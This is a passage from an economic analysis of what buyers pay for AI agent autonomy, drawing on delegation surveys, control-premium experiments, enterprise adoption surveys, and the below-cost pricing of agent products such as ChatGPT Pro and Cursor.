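| ChatGPT and Codex, 2026 | Strong, supervised | Strong, agent | Use |
| Perplexity Search and Computer | Strong, supervised | Strong, agent, if the models match | Time and dissatisfaction |
| Comet, ordinary and agentic queries | Weak, supervised | Weak, agent | Use |
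| Operator and ChatGPT's agent mode | Weak, supervised | Weak, agent | Usability only |
| Cursor after the agent became the default | Weak, supervised | Agent, on a partly better model | Merged code |
| Cursor's Tab and agent, 2025–2026 | Weak, supervised | Strong, agent | Use |
| Three generations of coding tools on GitHub | Weak, supervised | Strong, agent | Commits and releases |
| Cursor as models improved | Weak, agent | Strong, agent | Messages |
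| Claude Code and Codex, third quarter of 2026 | Strong, agent | Stronger, agent | Revenue |

Only the last row involves money, and both of its products are agents. Three of the four cells have had a price at some point. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month before it included an agent, Devin cost $500 when it was new and unreliable, and businesses now pay for Claude Code by the token. Nobody seems to have priced the fourth cell, a strong model sold only as a supervised product.

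Claude Enterprise users without Claude Code spend less than $75 a month on average, but they are only a rough comparison group, for the reasons given in the previous section. Token prices don't show what buyers pay for autonomy either, because Anthropic charges the same rate whether a person or an agent decides what to do with the answer. A seller could measure this premium by offering customers a discount on Claude Code or Codex in exchange for keeping approvals permanently on. A customer's autonomy premium would be the smallest discount she would accept.

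## Surveys and experiments on how much people want to delegate

People often choose not to let an agent act on its own, even when it costs nothing extra, and usage records rarely show why. They may expect the agent to make mistakes, or they may dislike handing over a decision however well the agent would make it. Better models should reduce the worry about mistakes but not the dislike of delegating. Researchers have tried to separate the two reasons by asking people directly, and economists have measured how much money people give up to stay in control.

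### What people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey used 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (scored 0) to "the entire amount" (4). Respondents also named the most they would pay for an automated version of the task, either as a one-time payment or as a monthly subscription.

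| Area of life | Desired automation (0–4, mean) | Median payment, once | Median payment, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 | $5 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 | $5 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 | $5 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 | $5 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 | $2 |

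Few people wanted all or nothing. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15% of their answers and "none" in 16%.

People's desire to delegate was a poor guide to what a seller could charge. Travel ranked first among the areas people wanted to automate but close to last in what they would pay, while work ranked sixth for automation and first for payment. Across all the tasks, respondents who wanted more automation were more likely to offer some money, but among respondents who offered any, those who wanted more automation did not offer significantly more. Offers were larger when respondents expected to save more.

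The dollar amounts are weak evidence. Respondents did not have to pay the amounts they gave, about 30% of the answers were zero, and one was $200,000. The median of $5 a month was for one task, so it does not clearly show that people would pay less than $20 for an agent that does many. The question compared automation with doing the task by hand, so the answers do not measure an autonomy premium.

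Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of desired automation. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.47 points more desired automation. Respondents were told to assume that the system could do the whole task, but many apparently still doubted that it could, which affected their answers. People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to take the lead, had used AI for the task before, or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy varied widely between areas but had no independent link to desired automation.

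### Doing the work and having the last word

Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale from "human" to "automated" fails to distinguish four separate choices. Execution is how much of the task the AI performs, and collaboration is how involved the person remains. Leadership is how far the AI directs the work. Authority is whether a person must approve consequential actions, or can override them. One respondent would give an agent nearly all of the execution but none of the authority, wanting it to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

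Their statistical case for separating automation from collaboration is that desired automation rose with desired AI leadership but had no independent link to collaboration. If the two were opposites, people who wanted more automation should have wanted less collaboration. But the survey asked how much collaboration the task would need to succeed, not how much respondents would like, so the missing link may be weak evidence of their preferences.

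The case for treating authority separately is stronger, although it rests on written answers rather than a rating. Two people might both want an agent to do "the entire amount" of an email but disagree about whether it may send it, and only the question of sending concerns autonomy in the sense used here.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. In the written answers, 48% asked the AI to do the task or take an action itself and 66% asked for help or guidance, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. More would probably have done so if the survey had asked, but the written answers alone don't show that most people want that right.

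### An email sent without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience delegating to agents. Each student used OpenClaw for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule, and checking which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

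On five-point scales, the students' trust averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the others. In written comments, all 20 objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret" and attribute it to the agent exceeding its permission, not to errors.

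The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The students had been told to have the agent draft *and send* the email, so it did what they asked. They also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others. One student admitted having prompted the agent to send the email but still wanted to review it first, in case something needed adding or removing. People want a preview partly because the draft may be wrong, so a complaint about not getting one could reflect concern about quality as well as permission. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, which could have affected the ratings. A better test would give everyone an equally good email and randomly choose who sees it before it goes out.

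The study is more convincing about where people want control. The researchers designed the assignment check to be high-stakes, and the students may have seen it that way, but it produced the weakest demand for approval (2.40). The agent only recommended a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything, whereas the email had already reached someone else.

This would matter for pricing because approving the last step takes little time. Suppose a student needs ten minutes to find her notes and write an email, but 30 seconds to read a finished draft. An agent that stops before sending saves her nine and a half minutes, and one that sends the email itself saves her ten. She could highly value an agent that prepares the email on its own, yet pay nothing extra for one that also sends it, or even demand a discount.

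### How much involvement workers want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked similar questions about paid work. Between January and May 2025 they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that the workers actually did, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

| Level | The person's part in the task |
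|---|---|
| H1 | None; the agent does everything |
| H2 | Minimal input |
| H3 | Equal partnership |
| H4 | Input that the agent needs in order to succeed |
| H5 | Continuous involvement |

H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the remaining 25.6%. But the question was how much collaboration the task would *need*, as in the later survey by Wheeler and colleagues. A worker who chose H3 may have been predicting that the agent would fail alone, and might have chosen H1 for an agent that could do the task alone.

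In a separate question, Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they wanted an AI system to do a task completely, if it could. They report a positive attitude on 46.1% of tasks, meaning an average rating above 3 out of 5. But a 3 meant "moderately" and even a 2 meant "slightly", and only about 6% of tasks averaged 2 or less. The same answers could therefore suggest reluctance or enthusiasm, depending on the cutoff.

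### Paying to stay in control

Surveys cannot easily separate a dislike of delegating from a fear of mistakes. Two older economics experiments, neither involving AI, separated them by comparing people's choices with their own estimates or valuations of the outcomes.

In the first experiment, reported in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), each student was assigned a quiz and an anonymous partner with a different quiz. She saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds, then estimated her chance of answering her own questions correctly and her partner's chance of answering his. A payment rule rewarded honest estimates. She then learned about the next stage, where she made ten choices between a bet that paid $20 if she answered a certain question correctly and one that paid $20 if her partner answered a different question correctly. The screen showed her two estimates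 but not the questions. Everyone took the quiz after making these choices.

Suppose a participant gave herself a 40% chance of success and her partner 45%. Betting on herself was worth $8 on average and betting on her partner $9, so if she bet on herself, she gave up an average of $1 to control the result. Overconfidence cannot explain this choice, because her 40% estimate already includes any overconfidence.

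Most participants behaved as if they had a fixed limit on how much they would give up to keep control. This limit, the control premium, averaged 3.1 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on how Owens and colleagues treated people who never clearly gave up money. On a $20 bet, that is $0.62 to $1.19, or 8% to 15% of average earnings from the bets. On the stricter method, 45 of 69 participants had no control premium, 18 had a positive one, and six would have paid to avoid control. The published version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), gives the same range of 8% to 15% and reports that participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, when 56.4% would have maximised their expected earnings.

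Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a similar preference for control in a different game. One player could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or delegate both decisions to a second player. She stated the minimum effort the second player would have to choose for her to delegate. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between delegating and keeping the decisions, and each option amounted to a gamble with known odds. The researchers later asked her to value the same two gambles without telling her where they came from. On average, players valued the gamble from delegating 16.7% more than the other. Since they had treated the two as equal during the game, they must have valued being in charge enough to make up the difference.

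Players valued being in charge more when the stakes were higher, so the value was more like a percentage of the stakes than a fixed amount. They also valued it more when their interests were better aligned with the other player's. If that carries over to software, users would still be reluctant to delegate to an agent whose goals exactly matched their own.

### The effect on the autonomy premium

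A taste for control lowers the agent's value in the formula from the first section. The invented buyer valued an agent on the strong model at $90 and the chat assistant at $35, a premium of $55. If the $90 left out her taste for control, and she discounted the agent by 8% to 15%, it would be worth $7.20 to $13.50 less to her, and her premium would fall to between $41.50 and $47.80. If the agent were worth only $38 before the discount, its $3 premium would disappear. A taste of this size would rarely stop someone from buying an agent that was much better than the alternative, but it could if the two were close in value.

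The prices buyers accept already reflect this preference, but estimates based on time saved do not. The $233 per task calculated earlier from Perplexity's figures therefore overstates what a buyer with this preference would pay.

The percentages may not apply to AI agents. The experiments involved handing control to another person, and participants in the quiz had to answer their own questions whichever bet they chose, so delegating saved them no work. People may also need only a little control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people rejected algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly adjust the result. Letting buyers preview and edit an agent's work might remove much of the discount.

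### A choice experiment on autonomy

Wheeler and colleagues asked about payment but did not vary the agent's autonomy or its accuracy. The choice experiment on consumer AI plans described in the first section left autonomy out too. An experiment designed to price it would show each respondent several pairs of agents, with the option of taking neither, and vary at least these features independently:

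| Feature | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| What the user approves | Every action; only actions she cannot undo; only the finished work; nothing |
| Tasks the agent gets right without help | 80%, 90%, 98% |
| Who pays for an uncorrected mistake | The user; the seller, up to a limit |
| Monthly price | $0, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200, $500 |

The prices cover the range of existing plans for individuals. Respondents need to see the accuracy figure because they would otherwise guess it and might assume that a more independent agent runs on a better model. The figure has to be the agent's accuracy before any correction, since a user who approves every action will catch some mistakes.

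The researcher would also have to decide how much of the user's time each agent takes. If both agents in a pair take the same amount, the choice measures only the user's preference for control. It measures the whole autonomy premium if the agent that asks more often also takes more time, as it would in practice. Giving each version to half of the respondents would let the researcher measure both separately.

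Suppose the choices imply that requiring approval only for irreversible actions, rather than for every action, raises an agent's appeal by 0.6 points, and that each extra dollar per month lowers it by 0.02. The change is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or $30 a month. Researchers should estimate this separately at each level of accuracy, because the premium could be negative at 80% and large at 98%. They could give respondents a budget and make one randomly chosen answer binding, so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully.

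### Reluctance, experience and the person who pays

People's stated preferences have so far been a poor guide to what they use. The ten occupations whose workers were keenest on automation in Shao and colleagues' survey accounted for only 1.26% of use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant, around the end of 2024. Shao and colleagues interpret this as demand that doesn't show up in early usage data. It could also mean that stated enthusiasm doesn't lead to much use, or that few people work in those occupations. Comparing the occupations' share of use with their share of employment would show whether the last explanation is right.

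Reluctance may fade with use, as the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users suggests. Respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted only slightly more of it automated (0.16 points on the four-point range), and they may have tried AI because they were already keener. Experience can also increase reluctance. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still outperformed humans. A company could test whether reluctance fades by asking new users which actions they want to approve and checking their settings three months later.

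The people in these studies are also often not the ones who would pay for an agent. Workers were less keen to automate a task if they enjoyed it or feared losing their job over it. Employers have less reason to share those feelings, and might pay for agents their staff don't want. But among workers who voiced concerns, distrust of AI's accuracy was more common than fear of job loss, and employers have good reason to share that distrust.

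## What enterprise surveys report about agent adoption

Most evidence about what employers want from agents comes from surveys of executives by consulting and research firms. In McKinsey's 2026 survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., *The state of AI in 2026*), 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported "scaling" AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Across all organisations, 37% of respondents credited AI with some effect on operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

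Published figures for adoption range from 12% to 75%, largely because the survey questions differ. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG polls US executives every quarter, and *KPMG's AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026. The research firm Gartner has surveyed managers of business software (Gartner, 2025), and it surveyed chief information officers (CIOs) for *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the technical teams that build agents.

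| Survey | Respondents | Definition of an agent | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders | "Some form" of AI agent | Piloting, deploying or already deployed | 75% |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | US executives | Not stated | "Building, testing, or deploying" | 62% |
| KPMG, second quarter of 2026 | 204 US leaders at firms with $1 billion or more in revenue | Not stated | "Deployment" | 53% |
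| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | 595 people at organisations of that size | Plans and carries out several steps autonomously | Scaling in at least one function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | 1,035 people at smaller organisations | As above | As above | 22% |
| Gartner, 2026 CIO survey | CIOs and technology executives | Not stated | Have deployed agents | 17% |
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders | Works towards a goal without human oversight | Considering, piloting or deploying | 15% |
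| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | All respondents | As in the other McKinsey rows | Scaling in IT, the most common function | 12% |
| Pan and colleagues, July–October 2025 | 60 teams with an agent in use or on trial | Uses a model and tools to carry out tasks of several steps | At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% |

The US Census Bureau's regular business survey includes many small firms that these samples miss. But its main AI question is about AI in general, so it can't show how many firms use agents.

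### How the question changes the answer

A large company can count as an adopter even if only one department uses agents. If each of eleven departments had an independent 5% chance of scaling an agent, 43% of companies would be scaling one somewhere. Real departments are not independent, but the McKinsey figures show the same effect. No more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, yet a little under 30% were at organisations scaling them in at least one. The shares for all eleven functions add up to 84%, so those organisations were scaling agents in about three functions on average.

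Counting pilots as adoption makes an even bigger difference. In the second quarter of 2026, KPMG also surveyed 100 leaders at asset management and private equity firms, of whom 19% were deploying agents, 52% piloting them and 29% exploring the idea. Adoption was therefore 19% or 71%, depending on whether pilots count. In its third-quarter results, KPMG describes the national figure of 62% as "deployment" in one place and "building, testing, or deploying" in another. A reader who takes the first description literally could greatly overestimate how many companies have agents in regular use.

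KPMG's series is more useful for the trend. The share with at least some agents deployed rose from 11% in early 2025 to 33% a quarter later, according to HRO Today's *Business leaders preparing for agentic AI transformation*, and reached 42% by the third quarter (KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025)). In the first three quarters of 2026 it was 55%, 53% and 62%. The rise from 11% to more than half is too large to be due to chance. But even a random sample of 204 people has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the dip to 53% is too small to be meaningful, and the jump to 62% may be too.

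KPMG has also published three figures for the share of companies running several agents together in the first quarter of 2026. The June report on its US survey gives 9% for companies "orchestrating" multiple agents across workflows, and the September report gives 6% for "multi-agent systems". KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), which covers 20 countries, gives 27%. Coordinated agents are unlikely to have been three times as common worldwide as in large American companies, so executives probably understood the questions differently.

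In the 2025 Gartner survey, adoption depended heavily on how autonomous the agent was. Three-quarters of the 360 respondents had an agent or were trying one, but only 15% of the same group were even considering one that needed no human oversight. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucinations (false output from the model), and only 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance in place. These answers suggest that respondents were more worried about mistakes than opposed to delegating.

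"No human oversight" is also a strict standard. A manager who wants an agent to work alone for an hour and then show her the result would have to answer no, even though she might pay a good deal for that hour of work. The 15% figure is a reasonable estimate of interest in removing oversight altogether, but it greatly understates interest in reducing it.

### Agent washing

Some of the products that executives count as agents may not be agents. Gartner (2025) uses "agent washing" to mean rebranding chatbots, AI assistants and older automation software as agents without adding substantial new abilities. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were "real". It did not name the 130 or explain how it had tested them, so the estimate is best read as an expert's guess that most sellers were exaggerating.

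Relabelling can raise reported adoption without anyone buying anything new. Suppose 20% of companies use an agent and another 30% use a customer service chatbot. If the chatbots' makers rename them agents, a survey that doesn't define "agent" could report a rise from 20% to 50%. McKinsey's definition reduces this risk somewhat, provided that respondents know how their software works, which an executive who has seen only the sales presentation may not.

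In a Gartner (2025) survey of marketing technology leaders, 45% of those piloting or using agents said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. This is weak evidence about the value of autonomy, because some of these respondents may have bought products that had little autonomy.

In its June 2025 announcement, Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. This forecast cannot be checked yet, though it is often quoted as a finding. Gartner still stood by it in August 2026, when an analyst at Gartner Japan built a talk around it, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). IT Brew's *Most enterprises will abandon vendor FDE-built AI by 2028* reports that Gartner has since predicted that seven in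 ten organisations will drop agents built for them by vendor engineers working inside the company. Gartner's reasons are high costs and a lack of staff who can maintain the agents once those engineers leave.

Even if Gartner's 40% cancellation forecast comes true, the result will be hard to interpret. Gartner gave no cancellation rate for ordinary software projects to compare it with, and in June 2025 it described most agent projects as early experiments, which companies run partly to find out what to cancel. A later Gartner survey suggests that cancelling can be a sign of good management. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) reports that the survey covered 2,002 CIOs and technology executives from May to July 2026. Those with guidelines for abandoning low-value AI already in use were 2.6 times as likely to be in the group with the best business results and the highest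 value from AI, as judged by their chief executives. Only 17% of CIOs had such guidelines.

A company may also cancel a project without rejecting agent products. It might give up on building its own invoice-processing agent and buy one instead, or keep paying for Claude Code throughout. The forecast covers projects, but most of the spending described in earlier sections was on subscriptions and metered use.

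### How many steps agents take alone

Pan and colleagues come closer to measuring autonomy, because they asked how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. They recruited 306 people who build agents and kept the answers about 86 systems that were in production or on trial with real users. Sixty respondents answered the question about steps. In 68% of their systems, a person intervened within ten steps, and in 47% after fewer than five.

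The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had fixed the order of the work in advance. One team's agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides only how to do each step. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

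Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed commercial models, and teams generally picked the most powerful one they could get. They said running costs were negligible compared with the cost of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. So they paid freely for capability but limited autonomy, mainly to keep the system reliable. Their decisions reflect the distinction Zheng and colleagues draw between what an agent can do and what its owner lets it do. Their spending also suggests that a higher price would not have put them off, although nobody asked them how high it could go.

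The number of steps an agent takes does not measure their consequences, however. An agent that reads 30 documents and writes a summary takes more steps than one that makes a single payment, but most companies would rather let the first run unsupervised. For this reason, some of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so engineers had to carry out the agents' recommendations.

The sample also limits the result. Pan and colleagues found respondents through agent-building events, an online course and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even in a random sample, 60 answers would give the 68% a margin of error of about 12 points. Most of the teams interviewed had built their own systems, so they differ from the programmers who buy Claude Code or Cursor. The answers date from 2025, before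 several of the model releases that Cursor and Anthropic associate with heavier use of agents. Asking the same question again in 2026 would show whether better models had led companies to loosen the limits.

Companies still limited AI's autonomy in 2026. In KPMG's third-quarter survey, 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which they prohibit AI from making decisions on its own. IT buyers in BCG's survey also preferred partial autonomy. Employers that buy agents usually delegate some work within limits they set.

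### What companies spend on copilots and agents

Few surveys try to measure spending. Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* estimates that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024. Menlo, a venture capital firm, combined a survey of about 500 US decision-makers with its own model of the market. It lists Anthropic among its investments, so it gains if others believe demand for AI is strong.

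About $8.4 billion of the total went to general-purpose products, which include both copilots and agents. Menlo attributes most of that to copilots. Another $7.3 billion went to products for particular departments, such as coding tools, many of which are also agents. Counting only the agents in the general-purpose category therefore understates what companies spend on agents.

Analysts who divide spending between copilots and agents must assign each product to one category, even if it includes both, as a ChatGPT business seat does. If they count that seat as an agent, they include payments for people who don't use Codex, who made up more than 80% of users on business plans in June 2026. Menlo Ventures (2025) also excludes AI features built into existing software, so its total misses agents included in programs that customers already had.

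The same research found that only 16% of companies' AI deployments were agents that could plan, act and adapt to the result. The other 84% followed a fixed sequence or passed requests along set routes. Pan and colleagues found a similar share in their interviews, where 16 of 20 teams used fixed workflows. The two studies drew on different people, so their agreement makes it more likely that much of the software that companies called agents in 2025 had little freedom to choose its own steps.

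Of these surveys, Menlo's comes closest to measuring demand in dollars. Its figures could be due to weak demand for autonomy in 2025, but they could equally be because copilots had been on sale for longer or because companies had found few agents that worked. To separate these explanations, Menlo would need to ask the same companies what they would pay for a copilot and for an agent if both ran on the same model.

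### Whether the money was well spent

A company that gains nothing from an agent should eventually stop paying for it, so reports of failure matter for demand. The best known, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots brought no return. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) say in the Menlo report that this claim rattled markets, and they answer it with evidence of broad adoption, productivity gains and "real revenue". The revenue is weak evidence against the MIT claim because it shows what customers paid, not what they got back.

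Criticism of the study's method is more damaging. The successful 5% was a share of all the organisations studied, including those that had never run a pilot. If 100 companies look at a product, 25 try it and five profit from it, the success rate is 5% of companies but 20% of pilots. The second figure is much less alarming, and it happens to match the success rate Gartner gives for companies' uses of AI in general. The study also relied on what executives said, so it could not distinguish companies that never measured the effect of their pilots from those that measured it and found nothing.

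How many companies benefit also depends on how large the benefit must be. These results all come from surveys in 2026:

| Survey | Benefit reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Measurable business value from AI | 58% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |
| IT-Online, reporting Gartner | Significant or transformational value from AI | 13% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | At least 5% of operating profit, and "significant" value | 6% |

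In McKinsey's survey, 94% of respondents failed the strictest of these tests, although more than a third reported some effect on profit. A figure like MIT's 95% is therefore believable as a measure of how rare large, demonstrable gains are, but it does not show that 95% of pilots were a waste of money. None of the four results is about agents alone.

The share of McKinsey's respondents reporting a profit from AI could have stayed at 37% even if agents were profitable, because few respondents had begun scaling them. The rise in agent use from 27% to 40% was among large organisations, which supplied 36% of respondents, so the organisations that began scaling agents represent less than 5% of the whole sample. If all of them had made money from agents, and 37% of them had already been reporting a profit from AI, the overall share reporting a profit would have risen by only about three percentage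 points. A survey of this size could easily miss a change that small.

The survey found that the 6% of respondents with the largest gains were over three times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents in most functions. Agents may have contributed to their profits, but these organisations also spent more on AI, redesigned more of their work around it and had more committed senior leaders, so the comparison can't isolate the agents' effect.

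### Spread, intention and price

Using different samples and questions, KPMG and McKinsey both found that many more large companies were using agents in 2026 than in 2025. Revenue alone could not have shown this, because a few very large customers can produce the same total as thousands of small ones. The surveys also suggest that companies mostly used agents for narrow tasks, with supervision.

The surveys are less reliable on what organisations plan to do. In Gartner's 2026 CIO survey, 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. McKinsey's results are a reason to treat such expectations with caution. In 2025, 32% of its respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Plans to deploy agents may prove more accurate because buying software is easier than cutting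 jobs, but respondents can still report a planned purchase without committing any money.

Most of these surveys barely measure willingness to pay. A company that gives 20 people a Claude Enterprise seat for $400 a month and one that spends millions on automated programming could both say they are scaling agents. Neither has to say at what price it would stop paying. Many executives couldn't say anyway, because they don't know what they pay now. Gartner (2026) found that about 11% of organisations did not know what the respondent's department had spent on AI in 2025. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, only 26% had a full, real-time view of what their AI systems cost to run.

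The most informative answers are about limits on use. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said so of agents. A company that holds back for this reason has either found tasks that aren't worth the current price or used up a budget set in advance. Organisations with the largest gains from AI were about three times as likely as others to have limited their use of coding agents. They probably used the agents much more, until the next task was no longer worth its cost, so the limits don't show that they valued agents less.

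Thirty-two percent of McKinsey's respondents also said that their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the same thing with a coding agent. Suppose the software would have cost $100,000 a year, and the company spends $60,000 a year of its engineers' time building and maintaining a replacement. The agent is then worth up to $40,000 a year to the company on that job, compared with buying the software. A survey could estimate the autonomy premium by asking for those two amounts and for what the job would have cost with a copilot on the same model.

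## Prices below cost, and what happened when prices rose

Companies that limit their use of agents do so because each task adds to the bill. Many other customers never faced that choice, because they had a flat-rate or free plan, or because the seller's investors were paying part of the cost. Buyers who pay a subsidised price still value the agent at that price or more. But a low price also attracts people who would not pay the full cost, and a plan with no charge per task encourages tasks that nobody would pay for.

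### Who covers the difference

A company that sells an agent below cost may cover the loss in one of three ways. It may use investors' money. It may rely on light users of a flat-rate plan to subsidize heavy ones, so that it profits overall while losing money on the heavy users. Or it may give access away as marketing, paid for out of other revenue or investors' money, in the hope that some free users will subscribe.

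OpenAI is the largest example of investors covering losses. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites 2025 accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Much of OpenAI's spending went to developing new models and other work besides serving subscribers, so these figures do not show how much a $20 subscription cost to provide.

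Light users can cover heavy ones without any help from investors. A flat-rate plan loses money on a user when

*cost per task × number of tasks > price*

Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and each task uses 50 cents of computing. The seller loses money on anyone who runs more than 40 tasks. If light users run 10 tasks a month and heavy users run 150, they cost the seller $5 and $75 respectively. The result for 100 subscribers depends on the mix:

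| Heavy users | Revenue | Computing cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,000 | $1,200 | $800 profit |
| 20 | $2,000 | $1,900 | $100 profit |
| 30 | $2,000 | $2,600 | $600 loss |

The seller loses $55 a month on every heavy user in all three rows. Light users cover that loss when there are 10 or 20 heavy users, but with 30, some of the money has to come from elsewhere. A plan's profit therefore does not show that its heaviest users would pay what they cost to serve. Agents make this problem worse because they can keep working while the user is away.

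Free access can change who uses a product as well as how much they use it. *State of AI* (2026) examines traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Programming often accounted for more than 80% of the tokens used by models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In late November 2025 the mix suddenly broadened to include role-play and academic work. Some consumer apps were offering an xAI model free at the time, which probably brought in many people who were not developers. These people found the model worth trying, but they may not have been willing to pay for it.

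### The last task on a flat-rate plan

Once a subscriber has paid, another task costs her nothing until she reaches her limit, so she will run any task that is worth the effort of writing the instructions and looking at the result. She may therefore run a task that is worth a few cents to her, even if it uses several dollars of computing.

Two people with the same usage can place very different values on it. Suppose the first task of the month is worth $6 to one subscriber and $1 to another, and for both, the value of each further task falls steadily to zero at the 150th. Each pays a $20 monthly fee and runs 150 tasks, which are worth about $450 in total to the first subscriber and about $75 to the second. If the seller instead charged the 50-cent cost of each task, the first subscriber would still run about 137 tasks, but the second would run only 75.

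An analyst who sees 150 tasks and values each at 50 cents would get $75 for each subscriber. That is far too low for the first and right for the second only by coincidence. The 50 cents also overstates the value of the last task for both. Claims that a $200 plan delivers many times its price in "value" usually rest on the same calculation, with the seller's price per token in place of the 50 cents. They measure what the same use would have cost at per-token prices, but many subscribers would have used less if they had paid that way.

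### Losses on ChatGPT Pro and at Cursor

The best-known evidence that heavy users are subsidized comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because people used it much more than expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*). He did not say how large the loss was or which costs it included. The Decoder reported an estimate that Pro was bringing in at least $25 million a month, which implies at least 125,000 subscribers at $200 each.

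People often cite the remark in discussions of agents, but it came shortly before OpenAI released Operator and deep research, when Pro subscribers were mostly using a chat assistant with a strong model and generous limits. It shows that some people will use AI heavily when extra requests are free, but it is not evidence that OpenAI was selling autonomous agents below cost.

Cursor's losses are more relevant, because its product was an agent by the time the losses became public. The Information reported that the company's gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026 and had only recently turned positive by the spring. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so Cursor spent $123 on serving them for every $100 they paid. The true gap may have been wider, because The Information cites Cursor as a start-up that counts part of its spending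 on running models as marketing. If that part was $10 per $100 of revenue, spent on free users for example, including it would lower the margin to −33%.

But Cursor could have lost money even if customers paid the full cost of the computing, because it bought much of its model use from companies such as Anthropic at prices that included those companies' profit. Its investors covered the gap between what programmers paid Cursor and what Cursor paid its suppliers. Margins may also have recovered because Cursor can run its own Composer models without paying Anthropic, and it keeps more of each subscription as it moves more work to them. The recovery therefore does not show that customers accepted a higher price.

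### Anthropic's costs

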